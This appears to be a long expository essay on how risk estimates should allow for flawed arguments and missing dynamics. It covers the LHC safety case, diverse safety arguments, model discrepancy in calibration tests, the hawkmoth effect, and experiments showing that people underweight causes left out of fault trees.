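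Ord and colleagues asked what would make the LHC's risk acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance that the safety case is flawed were one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They knew of no argument for a figure that low and thought the safety report should not be treated as final. They also praised the report's layered structure and said that further arguments and independent checks could considerably reduce the remaining doubt.

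### How much a second argument helps

If three arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. The LHC arguments are only partly independent, because a misunderstanding of quantum effects near black holes might invalidate the first two at once.

Safety engineers have studied this problem for software that protects nuclear plants. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) uses the same two-term formula. In its example, a system handles 4,603 test demands without failing, which supports 99% confidence that it fails less than once per thousand demands. This assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the engineers are only 99% sure of that, and treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is, their doubt about the claim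 roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%, and more tests of the same kind cannot bring it below 1%.

A second argument with different assumptions can get past that limit. Two independent arguments that each give 90% confidence together give 99%, but Bloomfield and Littlewood think such independence is unlikely in practice. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a case with one argument from testing and another from a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. A wrong specification could undermine both, since the people who judge the test results may also rely on it. With reasonably plausible numbers, adding the second argument cut the doubt to a third of its original level.

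With some other numbers, a second argument that came out entirely in favour of the system lowered confidence in it. This can be reasonable, because unexpectedly good results can be a sign that the standard used to judge them is faulty. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts assess real systems.

More recent work on safety arguments has kept this distinction. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) adds independent pieces of evidence together but only averages dependent ones. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found the 30-step problem again in a safety case about cyber misuse of AI. When every claim in a chain has to hold, overall confidence can fall towards zero as the chain grows. Thirty claims at 99% each leave 74%. The paper suggests looking into several diverse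 arguments for the same claim as a remedy. To guard against a missing dynamic, the arguments need to differ in what they leave out. Ten models of the rocket's flight by ten different teams should count as one model if they all treat the Moon as fixed.

### Could doubt just as well lower the estimate?

Allowing for a possible missing dynamic can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. It raises the estimate only when disaster is more likely if the argument is flawed than if it is sound. Ord and colleagues reply that they are discussing estimates so low that practically any alternative is higher. An estimate of one in a billion, for example, can rise much further than it can fall.

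They accept that the same reasoning lowers estimates close to certainty, as in Pope's complaint about Yudkowsky. Someone who argues that disaster is 99% likely, but allows a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and a 20% chance of disaster if it is, should estimate about 91% overall.

Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that dropping one won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to end in catastrophe, so the two possibilities cancel out. This doesn't hold for colliders, because physicists had described specific ways in which running the machine could do harm. The answer therefore depends on judging which mechanisms are plausible, which the formula can't do.

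*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before people must take it seriously. It replies to the same objection by arguing that the objection has little bearing on AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

Some people would prefer to ignore tiny probabilities. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* examines the policy of setting them to zero and then choosing the best remaining option. Anyone who does this should round the overall probability, not the in-model one. Otherwise they may ignore a one in a million risk because a report put it at one in a billion. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper on tiny probabilities and enormous values explains that people who discount small chances of huge benefits may have to let their choice depend on whether a stranger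 in a distant galaxy is attempting a rescue. But people who never discount such chances will accept a bet at almost any odds if the prize is large enough.

The argument also applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake. They suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance they are wrong and people should take reports at face value. The one in a billion estimate then becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

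### The number nobody knows

The hardest objection to answer is that P(X|not A) is close to guesswork, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. In the one-in-a-billion example, letting it range from zero to one puts the overall probability anywhere from one in a billion to one in a thousand. That range is too wide to be much use as an estimate, but it shows that the report's figure is the most optimistic end and that calculating the in-model probability to more decimal places doesn't improve the estimate.

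Bloomfield and Littlewood avoid guessing how likely a claim is to be false when the argument for it is flawed by assuming the worst case, that it is certainly false. This does little harm when the aim is 99% confidence, but it would replace any estimate of a one in a billion risk with the chance of a mistake in the argument. A more sensible starting point is the probability one would have given the disaster without the argument, because a failed argument for safety leaves people roughly where they were before they heard it. For a named dynamic, such as the 5% cause of failure, there may be direct evidence.

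Economists have approached the problem without requiring this number. In *Misspecification Averse Preferences*, Maselli (2025) describes a decision maker who is unsure which of several models fits best and also fears that even the best one describes the world poorly. Maselli represents this fear as caution in the person's preferences. Most people may not have this fear. In the experiments Aina and Schneider (2025) report in *Weighting Competing Models*, the most common rule was to give full weight to the model that best fitted the data. Someone who reasons this way about risk sets P(not A) to zero, which makes the second term zero.

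### Thorstad and Chappell on small credences

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a similar complaint about work on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. In *Rule high stakes in, not out*, Chappell cites Ord and colleagues and argues that 99% confidence in a low-stakes model does not make the expected stakes low. If that model puts the value of preventing a catastrophe at 1, and a rival model with 1% credence puts it at a million, the expected value is about 10,000, nearly all of it from the rival model.

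Chappell's targets included a 2022 paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, which argued that if the risk of extinction is high in every century, preventing one extinction achieves little, since another threat will soon follow. Preventing it has enormous value only if humanity is in a "time of perils", with high risk now and very low risk for ages afterwards. Thorstad thought this probably false. Chappell replied that the case for preventing extinction requires only a non-negligible credence in a time of perils.

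Responding on 26 December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad objects to assigning an implausible claim a probability like 1% without new evidence and then relying on high stakes to make it important. Anyone could do the same with an invented claim. Thorstad imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future must listen to endless Christmas carols, and would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Because countless such stories compete and can't all be true, most must have tiny probabilities.

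The time of perils hypothesis combines several claims. In the versions that produce the highest values, risk is now startlingly high, will drop within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and will then stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to give this combination a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵. If an argument depends on three separate claims, each with a 1% credence, those credences multiply to one in a million.

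In the comments, Chappell objected that Thorstad had misread the post, which was meant to explain how expected value works. The 1% was only an illustration for readers who found it reasonable. Chappell considered the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils, and noted that the post had already made an exception for high stakes that cancel out. Chappell also argued that Thorstad's 2022 paper commits a "best model fallacy" by calculating expected value from the most likely model alone.

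A reader of Chappell's post argued that believers in a time of perils are the overconfident ones, because they must assign an absurdly low probability to extinction in some far-off century, but later withdrew the argument. The expected future remains enormous even if the risk per century falls only in inverse proportion to the number of centuries already survived, which is not an absurd assumption.

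Chappell is right that showing a model is probably false does not show that the expected stakes are low, just as showing that a safety argument is probably sound does not show that a collider is safe. But the calculation requires a credence in the model, and Thorstad is right that someone has to argue for it. If the right credence in the example's rival model is one in a billion instead of 1%, the model adds only a thousandth to an expected value of about 1. A single night of watching the sky justifies a high credence in Bob's worry that the Moon moves. There is no such evidence for aliens who might teleport the rocket to safety, and the size of Alice's gain if they came does not make them more likely to come.

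## Computer tests in which the missing dynamic is known

Analysts can rarely measure how far a missing dynamic has distorted an estimate, because they don't know the true value. In a computer test, researchers specify the true process themselves. They generate artificial data from it, add random measurement errors, and fit a simpler model that leaves out one part of the process. They can then compare the model's estimates with the true values.

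A test like this can prove that leaving out a dynamic causes a particular kind of error, and measure that error in the case tested. It can't show how often the same error occurs in real models, because the researchers chose the process, the omission and the amount of noise, sometimes to make a point.

### A machine without friction

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, used a deliberately simple example that other researchers have since borrowed. A machine turns effort x into work y. The fitted model is a straight line,

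y = βx,

where β is the machine's efficiency. In the artificial reality, friction and similar losses take a growing share as the effort rises, and the machine's output is

ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

The true efficiency is 0.65, the slope of this curve at very low effort, where losses are negligible. The machine loses about 5% of its output at an effort of 1 and 17% at an effort of 4. The model has no friction, so it gives a straight line for any value of β and cannot match the curve.

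*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2014), a talk on the same example, gives estimates of β from samples spread evenly over three ranges of effort. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate under the model.

| Measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
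| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data makes the model more certain of a wrong value. In the middle column, the true value is about three standard deviations from the estimate after 11 measurements and almost seven after 91. Unlimited data would give 0.565 with no uncertainty. One estimate, 0.656, is close to the true value of 0.65, but only by luck, and it moves away with more measurements. The estimates also change with the range of effort, although the machine has only one efficiency. Friction losses are larger at high effort, and a straight line can fit them only with a lower β.

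Suppose the machine is a pump that must deliver 3.2 units of work in a flood, when it will run at an effort of 6. It will actually deliver only 3.0, so it is certain to fail and the cellar will flood. An engineer who has tested it only at efforts up to 4 would estimate the risk by extending the fitted line to 6. Taking more measurements would wrongly reassure the engineer, because the estimated chance of failure would fall from about 16% after 11 measurements to 2% after 31 and less than 0.1% after 91.

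Telling the engineer the true efficiency would make the forecast worse, because the error in β partly offsets the missing friction. With the true β of 0.65, the frictionless model predicts an output of 3.9, compared with about 3.4 using the wrong value.

A second example in O'Hagan's talk shows that a simplified model can overstate or understate a risk. An object in a hot medium heats up and then cools as the medium cools. The model's formula for the temperature at time t is θ₁t exp(−θ₂t), but the real temperature follows 10t(1 + t²/10)^(−1.5) and peaks at 12.17. Fitted to 91 measurements taken before time 1, the model predicts a peak of 19.42, with a standard deviation of 1.55. Fitted to 91 measurements between times 0.4 and 4, which include the peak, it predicts 11.85, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The first fit makes it almost certain that an object that cracks at 15 will fail, although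 the real temperature never gets that high. If the object cracks at 12, the second fit puts the chance of failure at only about 3%, although the real temperature does pass 12.

### Adding a term for what is missing

Model discrepancy is the difference between reality and the model's output when the model runs with its true or best parameter values. In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed that analysts include it in the equation as an unknown. For the machine, each measurement z becomes

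z = βx + δ(x) + ε,

where δ(x) is the discrepancy at effort x and ε is the random measurement error. They described δ with a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to smooth curves. Before any data come in, the process treats curves above and below zero as equally likely, and it contains no idea of why there is a gap.

With this term, the range of plausible values for β became much wider and no longer narrowed around a wrong value as the data grew. The average estimates were still too low. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, list them for this version of the simple machine as 0.535 with 31 measurements and 0.533 with 61, no closer to the true value of 0.65 than the estimates from the straight line alone.

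The reason is that data can't separate β from δ. At an effort of 4, the machine delivers 2.17. An efficiency β of 0.65 with a discrepancy δ of −0.43 gives that output, and so does an efficiency of 0.50 with a discrepancy of +0.17. For any β, some curve δ makes the sum fit perfectly, so even unlimited data couldn't determine β. Statisticians call such a model nonidentifiable.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added information about friction to the model. They required the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at zero effort, and the discrepancy to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. These conditions mean that the losses start at zero and grow with effort. The estimates rose to 0.641 and 0.638, close to the true value. But anyone who can specify those conditions already has a fair idea of what the model leaves out.

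Predicting within the range of the data is easier than finding β. At an effort of 1.5, the plain discrepancy term gave correct predictions that improved with more data, because the term only has to fill the gap between the line and nearby measurements. At an effort of 6, with all the data below 4, more measurements didn't help. The prediction there was still acceptable because its stated uncertainty was wide, but O'Hagan warns that predictions get worse further out, where the term has no nearby measurements to use and the forecast returns to the frictionless line. The intervals, though wide, may still be too narrow. Tests of the pump at low effort therefore couldn't settle whether it will cope with the flood.

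Li and Xiong tested how much an analyst needs to know about the missing dynamic. Their method requires an assumption about the average size of the discrepancy, either over all the data or over a part where the model should be nearly right. They tried it on the simple machine and on a falling ball, using a model of the ball that leaves out air resistance. The ball starts eight metres up with a downward speed of 1 m/s, and the analyst tries to recover the acceleration due to gravity, which the test sets at 10 m/s².

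| What the analyst assumes about the discrepancy | Machine's efficiency (truth: 0.65) | Gravity (truth: 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and fits the simple model as closely as possible | 0.566 | 7.41 |
| It averages zero over all the data | 0.574 | 7.64 |
| It averages zero at first (effort up to 1, or the first half second) | 0.629 | 8.86 |
| Its true average over all the data | 0.650 | 9.88 |

The first row assumes unlimited, error-free data, and the others are averages over repeated tests with 61 measurements. Leaving out air resistance makes gravity look a quarter weaker than it is. The default assumption in the second row barely helps. Most of the improvement comes in the third row, which requires only the rough knowledge that air resistance matters less while the ball is slow. The last row requires a number that analysts could calculate only if they already knew the answer.

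A more realistic test uses *Windkessel* models, which describe blood flow in the arteries. The simpler kind has two parameters, the resistance to flow and the capacity of the arteries to stretch. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) used a three-parameter version to generate data for several artificial patients, then fitted the two-parameter version to that data. Fits without a discrepancy term systematically underestimated both parameters. Adding the term gave estimated ranges that included the true values for every patient, though some were very wide. Pooling information about the discrepancy across patients then narrowed the uncertainty by about a third for resistance and almost half for the capacity to stretch. This worked because the omission had nearly the same effect in every patient. In a related test, *Bayesian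 Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) also found biased and overconfident estimates when the fit ignored the discrepancy.

With a plain discrepancy term, the range of estimates included the true values for the arteries but not for the machine. O'Hagan's explanation is that the estimates stay biased unless the real discrepancy happens to be the kind the analyst expected.

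### When the gap shows in the data

Analysts can sometimes see from the data that a model is missing a term. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the residuals, the differences between measurements and fitted predictions, form a smooth or correlated pattern. Random errors alone would scatter around zero.

The simple machine shows how easily noise can hide such a pattern. Over efforts up to 4, the best straight line is at most 0.06 too low at first and about 0.09 too high at the end. The uncertainties in O'Hagan's table imply random errors of roughly 0.25 in each measurement, several times larger than the pattern. O'Hagan notes that even in this trivial example it takes a lot of data to see any curve. After 91 measurements, the estimate of β is badly wrong relative to the uncertainty the model gives for it, yet the fit still looks respectable.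 Li and Xiong used much smaller measurement errors, about 0.01, so anyone who plotted the residuals would notice the bend.

A pattern in the residuals doesn't identify its cause either. Smyl's (2025) review of methods for handling model error lists both numerical approximations and omitted physics as sources of discrepancy. Residuals can also miss a problem entirely. If the pump's motor overheats only at efforts above 5, residuals from tests at efforts below 4 won't show it.

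### Internal and external discrepancy

*Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) divides the gap between a model and reality into two parts instead of estimating it all from data. One part, internal discrepancy, can be measured by experimenting on the model itself. Analysts can vary numbers that the model normally holds fixed, let constants drift over time, add small random shocks at each step or solve the equations more precisely. If one of these changes alters the results a lot, the simplification it relaxes matters.

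External discrepancy covers everything such experiments don't test, including processes the modellers know they left out, processes nobody has thought of, and simplifications they could have tested but had no time for. The boundary between internal and external discrepancy therefore depends partly on how the program is written. For Alice, the Moon's motion is internal only if her program has an entry for it that she can change.

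Goldstein and colleagues tried the method on a standard model of prey and predators. With f₁ for the number of prey and f₂ for the number of predators, the equations are

df₁/dt = x₁f₁ − x₂f₁f₂ and df₂/dt = x₂f₁f₂ − x₃f₂.

The three constants set how fast prey breed, how much the species interact and how fast predators die. Both populations rise and fall in waves, and predators peak after prey. In the artificial reality, unlike in the model, chance affected individual births and deaths, the rates varied by about 5% either way over the period, and the starting populations were 1,910 and 710 instead of 2,000 and 800.

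They ran the model with 750 combinations of the constants and provisionally allowed it an error of 15%. Sixty matched the data on the first population peak closely enough. Some allowance of this kind is necessary because an analyst who expects a perfect match can wrongly rule out a useful model, according to *Discussion*, in the documentation for the statistical software package mogp-emulator.

They then reran each surviving combination 200 times with altered starting populations and drifting rates. In the case they examined most closely, uncertainty about the starting populations mattered most early on, and the drift sometimes mattered more later. Across the runs, errors at the first peak tended to go with errors at the second. The researchers used that link to correct their forecasts of the second peak, making them more accurate and less uncertain.

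The result is encouraging, but the researchers let the rates drift because they suspected a seasonal effect, and the artificial reality contained one. They gave it a different shape (a sine wave in the experiments and a parabola in the reality), so they hadn't simply copied the answer. For everything else they allowed an external discrepancy of 2% of the model's output, a nominal figure that didn't come from any experiment. A disease that killed most of the predators would cause an external discrepancy far larger than 2%.

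Besides using a round number for external discrepancy, Goldstein and colleagues suggest that analysts imagine an improved model and judge how its results would differ from the present model's. In earlier work on a possible shutdown of the Atlantic's circulation, Goldstein and a co-author imagined adding a compartment of ocean to a simple model and worked out what the added flow might do. This makes the judgement more explicit, but the analyst still has to think of the compartment.

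### A slightly wrong equation for a fish pond

The missing friction changed the machine's output by up to a sixth over the range of the middle column. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) presents a test in which a much smaller error in a model's form does disproportionate harm.

Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The model calculates next week's value from this week's with the formula

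4r(1 − r).

The true rule mixes in a little of another formula:

0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³).

The two curves nearly coincide on a graph. Their predictions over a single week never differ by more than 0.005, or half a percent of the pond's capacity.

Nobody can count the fish exactly, so the researchers took 1,024 starting values consistent with one observation and ran each forward under both rules. The share of a rule's runs that end in a given range is its forecast probability of finding the population there. The two forecasts overlapped fairly well after two weeks and after four. After eight weeks they barely overlapped, and the model assigned a very low probability to the actual population and high probabilities to populations that did not occur.

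The breakdown is fast because the model is chaotic. Under its rule, a small error doubles every week on average, so an error of 0.005 after one week would reach about 0.64 by the eighth, more than half the full range. Chaos also magnifies errors in the first count of the fish, which is known as the butterfly effect. But a forecaster with the true rule can allow for a bad count by giving probabilities instead of a single number, and in the test those probabilities remained informative. If the rule is wrong, the probabilities themselves are wrong. Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect and consider it worse than the butterfly effect.

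They conclude that even the slightest structural error in any nonlinear model (one whose outputs are not simply proportional to its inputs) compromises the model's ability to give probabilities fit for decisions. They support this with mathematical results on structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour intact. They want anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model to show first that it is structurally stable, because many systems are not.

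Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that small structural differences can ruin a forecast. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy made landfall in 2012, the European weather model predicted that the storm would hit New York, while an American one predicted that it would head out to sea. Adding the chemistry of polar clouds to models of the atmosphere produced an ozone hole that no change to the starting conditions would have created. But they report that climate and weather modellers find such cases unusual, and that most small changes to a model's structure make little difference.

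Nabergall and colleagues object mainly to the mathematics. Structural stability is an extremely strict guarantee. A system lacks it if even the smallest changes to its equations can include one that alters the pattern of behaviour, though all the other nearby equations could still give almost identical forecasts. Even the exception might hardly affect any number a forecaster cares about, because the definition concerns the shape of the behaviour and not the size of the error. The butterfly effect is a far stronger claim, that almost every slightly different starting point leads somewhere far away. Nabergall and colleagues offer the solar system as a counterexample, since it is not structurally stable and yet astronomers predict it very well.

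They also dispute that the mathematics shows that the problem is typical of nonlinear models. Calling it typical requires a way to measure what share of those models have it, and the space of possible equations has no natural measure. The results that Frigg and colleagues cite concern a different property, whether examples exist arbitrarily close to any given system. Examples can be that close without being typical, just as fractions lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line but take up none of its length.

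Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail, and maintain that structural error in a structurally unstable model limits its probability forecasts in principle. But that limit may take effect so far in the future that no decision depends on it. Nabergall and colleagues have the better argument about how common the problem is. The pond is one system, with a rule that makes errors grow quickly, and the published forecasts start from one observation. The pond example proves that a tiny difference between two equations does not guarantee similar forecasts, but finding out whether a particular model has the problem requires evidence about that model.

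Some of that evidence is easy to collect. The pond's forecaster could have run an internal discrepancy experiment by trying a handful of slightly altered formulas, without knowing which one was true. Their forecasts would have agreed for the first few weeks and diverged by about the eighth, which is a good reason not to plan two months ahead.

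## Experiments on whether people notice missing causes of failure

The forecaster at the fish pond already had a formula and so could try changing it. But when a model leaves something out entirely, someone first has to notice that it is missing. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, often with fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches.

### How a fault tree works

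An analyst starts a fault tree with one failure at the top, such as a flooded cellar, and draws below it the events that could cause it. Each event gets its own causes, until the branches end in the failures of single parts. Andrews and Lunt's *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* describes using the finished tree to find the smallest combinations of part failures that make the system fail, and to calculate how probable that failure is. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) traces such methods to American aerospace and missile programmes of the early 1960s, and ranks fault trees among the most important techniques in risk assessment.

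Gates connect the levels of the tree. At an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough to cause the event above, while at an AND gate all of them must happen. Suppose a cellar floods in a given winter if the pump's motor burns out (2%) or the power fails (3%). If the two are independent, the risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.9%. If a battery takes over in a power cut but fails one time in ten, a flood from a power cut requires both failures. Its probability drops to 0.3%, and the total risk falls to 2.3%.

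An analyst who forgot about power cuts would leave an input out of the OR gate and get 2%. One who remembered them but forgot the battery would leave an input out of the AND gate and get 4.9%.

Some trees have a last branch for "all other problems". Like the discrepancy term in the computer tests, this branch stands for whatever the analyst left out, and someone has to guess its size.

### The car that would not start

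Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested those guesses in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), using a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the wording and figures. The full tree had six branches for specific causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed at least a minute by a starting failure and estimated how many of the delays belonged to each branch.

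Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw one without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 26 saw one without those for the battery, fuel and engine. In the instructions, the researchers warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. They later repeated the task with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen of them saw the full tree, and 16 saw the first pruned tree.

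On the full tree, students gave 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "other". On the tree without those three branches, "other" would have risen to 46.8% if people had noticed what was missing and moved its share there, but it rose only to 14%.

| Group, and branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people ignored the gap | "Other" as people judged it | "Other" if people allowed for the whole gap |
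|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The column for ignoring the gap comes from deleting the missing branches from the full-tree answers and scaling up the rest to total 100%. Most of the near-doubling of "other" in the first row would have happened even if the students had noticed nothing, so it is less encouraging than it sounds. Their other answers were also close to the scaled-up figures. Scaling up predicts 43.2% for the battery and 31.6% for fuel, and the students gave 43.2% and 30.9%.

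Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to missing causes as lay people, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed to account for those causes, while students given the same tree made about 4% of it. Still, the mechanics' figure for "other" was less than half what it should have been, and the difference between the mechanics and the students is uncertain because the groups were so small.

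"Should" here is measured against what people said about the full tree, not against a garage's repair records. Among people who saw the full tree, students blamed the battery for 26% of failures, while mechanics blamed it for 41%. The experiment shows that the answers to the two trees are inconsistent, but not which answers are closer to the truth about cars.

Because the shares had to add up to 100, this first study could not show whether people also thought that failures were rarer. A second study reproduced the original result and also found that people who saw pruned trees judged a starting failure from any cause to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did.

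An analyst can make a similar undercount when adding an allowance for unlisted causes to a count of listed ones. Suppose a taxi firm knows that the causes on the first pruned tree stop its cars 50 times in 10,000 starts. If the firm thinks "other" makes up 14% of failures, it will expect 50/0.86, or about 58 failures in total. If it thinks "other" makes up 46.8%, it will expect about 94.

The amount of detail in a tree mattered much less. People who saw only a branch's name judged it roughly as troublesome as it seemed with all its causes drawn in. But when the researchers presented the same set of problems as two branches instead of one, people attributed about 30% more failures to those problems.

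### Managers and doctors

Dubé-Rioux and Russo repeated the experiment in 1988 with managers from the hospitality industry, removing six of the twelve causes in one branch of a tree. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence*, very little of the probability of those six causes went to "all other".

Doctors make a similar mistake with diagnoses. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half judged the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half judged a longer list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the same possibilities,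 now split into the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", a total of 69%. They gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% from doctors with the short list.

Every doctor knows about appendicitis, so a gap in medical knowledge can't explain the result. Leaving out possible causes can also change which tests people recommend, not just the numbers they write on a form. In another of their experiments, 148 medical students read about a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache. All of them read that many diagnoses were possible. When the text named only sinusitis as an example, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions.

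### Why the gap is hard to see

People may reasonably assign a small share to "other" because they trust that whoever drew the tree was competent and listed the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* by varying how credible the story behind the tree was. Their participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree looks like, but Russo and Kolzow could trace none of the shortfall to credibility.

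Russo and Kolzow found more support for two other explanations, availability and ambiguity. Availability is the tendency to judge something likely when examples come easily to mind, and a cause that isn't on the page comes to mind less easily. Ambiguity means that people disagree about which causes belong in which category. For example, someone who thinks of a corroded cable might file it under "battery" when the branch where it belongs is missing. Russo and Kolzow treat availability as a broad threat to such estimates, and ambiguity as an added problem whenever the tree's designer can't remove it.

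Forgetting is also only part of the explanation. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying later within a year, living between one and ten years, or living longer. Exactly one of these must happen, so the four average estimates should have added to about 100%, but they added to 164%. The physicians surely knew that a patient might live for five years, so they seem to have given extra weight to whichever outcome the question mentioned. When medical students estimated only the probability of survival or death in hospital, the two averages added to 99%.

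A later explanation is that people's estimates depend on how many categories are listed. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports five studies in which estimates leaned towards equal shares for every category. The paper suggests that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. It argues that forgetting, ambiguity and guesses about what the experimenter wants cannot fully account for this bias. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it also affected leading experts in decision analysis.

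In the car tree with seven branches, equal shares would give "other" and any three named branches a combined 57%. In the tree with four branches, "other" alone would get 25%. A person who forgot nothing could therefore still fall short by up to 32 percentage points, but only by giving every branch the same share. The students did not do that, and their shortfalls were 33 and 38 points, so something besides the pull towards equal shares must have contributed.

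If a tendency to give each branch an equal share explains even part of the result, the full tree is not a neutral standard. It may have led people to overestimate small branches such as mischief, just as the pruned tree led them to underestimate "other". Slovic and colleagues describe the same danger outside the laboratory. An engineer who explains why each possible leak from buried nuclear waste is improbable may leave an audience thinking they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong.

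### Asking people for more causes

As a remedy, Dubé-Rioux and Russo tried having people come up with further causes themselves. If people miss causes because they are hard to bring to mind, this should help, at least with causes they can recall with some effort. It cannot help with causes that no participant has heard of, so analysts also search in other ways, such as asking outsiders to review the tree.

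Trying to think of causes can itself mislead people. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports an experiment in which people who generated more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who generated fewer. They found the longer task harder, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few causes were left to find. In further experiments, this effect came from people who knew relatively little about the subject. Those who knew more relied on the causes they recalled rather than on how easily they recalled them. They were also less biased by a pruned tree, though they still did not adjust for it completely. Listing causes therefore looks safer for specialists, and a long brainstorming session could make novices more complacent.

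Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to split broad categories into specific possibilities and to compare possibilities described in similar detail. Their experiment on abdominal pain supports part of this advice. Listing more diagnoses added 19 points to the probability doctors gave to the possibilities that a shorter list had grouped under "none of the above". But the researchers supplied the extra diagnoses, so the experiment does not show how many the doctors would have found by themselves.

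Listing more routes to an outcome does not always raise people's estimates of how likely it is. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, a more recent paper on a related question, examines what happens when people are told several routes to an outcome and the probability of each. On average they judge the outcome less likely, even though the probabilities add up. Across six experiments, a small proportion of participants who gave very low answers produced at least part of the effect, and helping people understand the numbers reduced it. The averages in the car study could hide a similar split, with a few people allowing for the missing causes and most ignoring them. There seems to be no recent replication of that study that could settle this.

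### From the questionnaire to professional risk models

The students in the car experiment spent a few minutes on a questionnaire about a tree that someone else had drawn, whereas an engineer may spend months building one with colleagues, component records and checklists. The experiment therefore bears more directly on people who read risk models, such as regulators and ministers, than on those who build them. A reader who sees a tidy tree with a small branch for "other" is in much the same position as the students.

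Builders have some advantages. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, expects experts to spot design errors fairly reliably, because they recognise the signs of flaws they have met before. Omissions are harder to find. An expert who judges a tree complete is probably comparing it with complete and incomplete trees they have seen before, and may miss an unfamiliar kind of omission. Engineers also prune trees to keep them manageable, and have to judge which branches are improbable enough to drop.

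Strigini is cautious about applying small experiments to particular experts, and warns that the survey's choice of sources favours a pessimistic view of human judgement. The survey uses the experiments mainly as counterexamples to the idea that we can generally trust expert intuition. I think they support a slightly stronger conclusion about rare disasters. Strigini argues that people acquire good intuition only if they see many similar problems and learn the right answers. Mechanics do this every working day, but someone who assesses the risk of a reactor meltdown may never see one. If mechanics underestimate what is missing from a fault tree for cars, reactor analysts have no obvious reason to do better by intuition alone.

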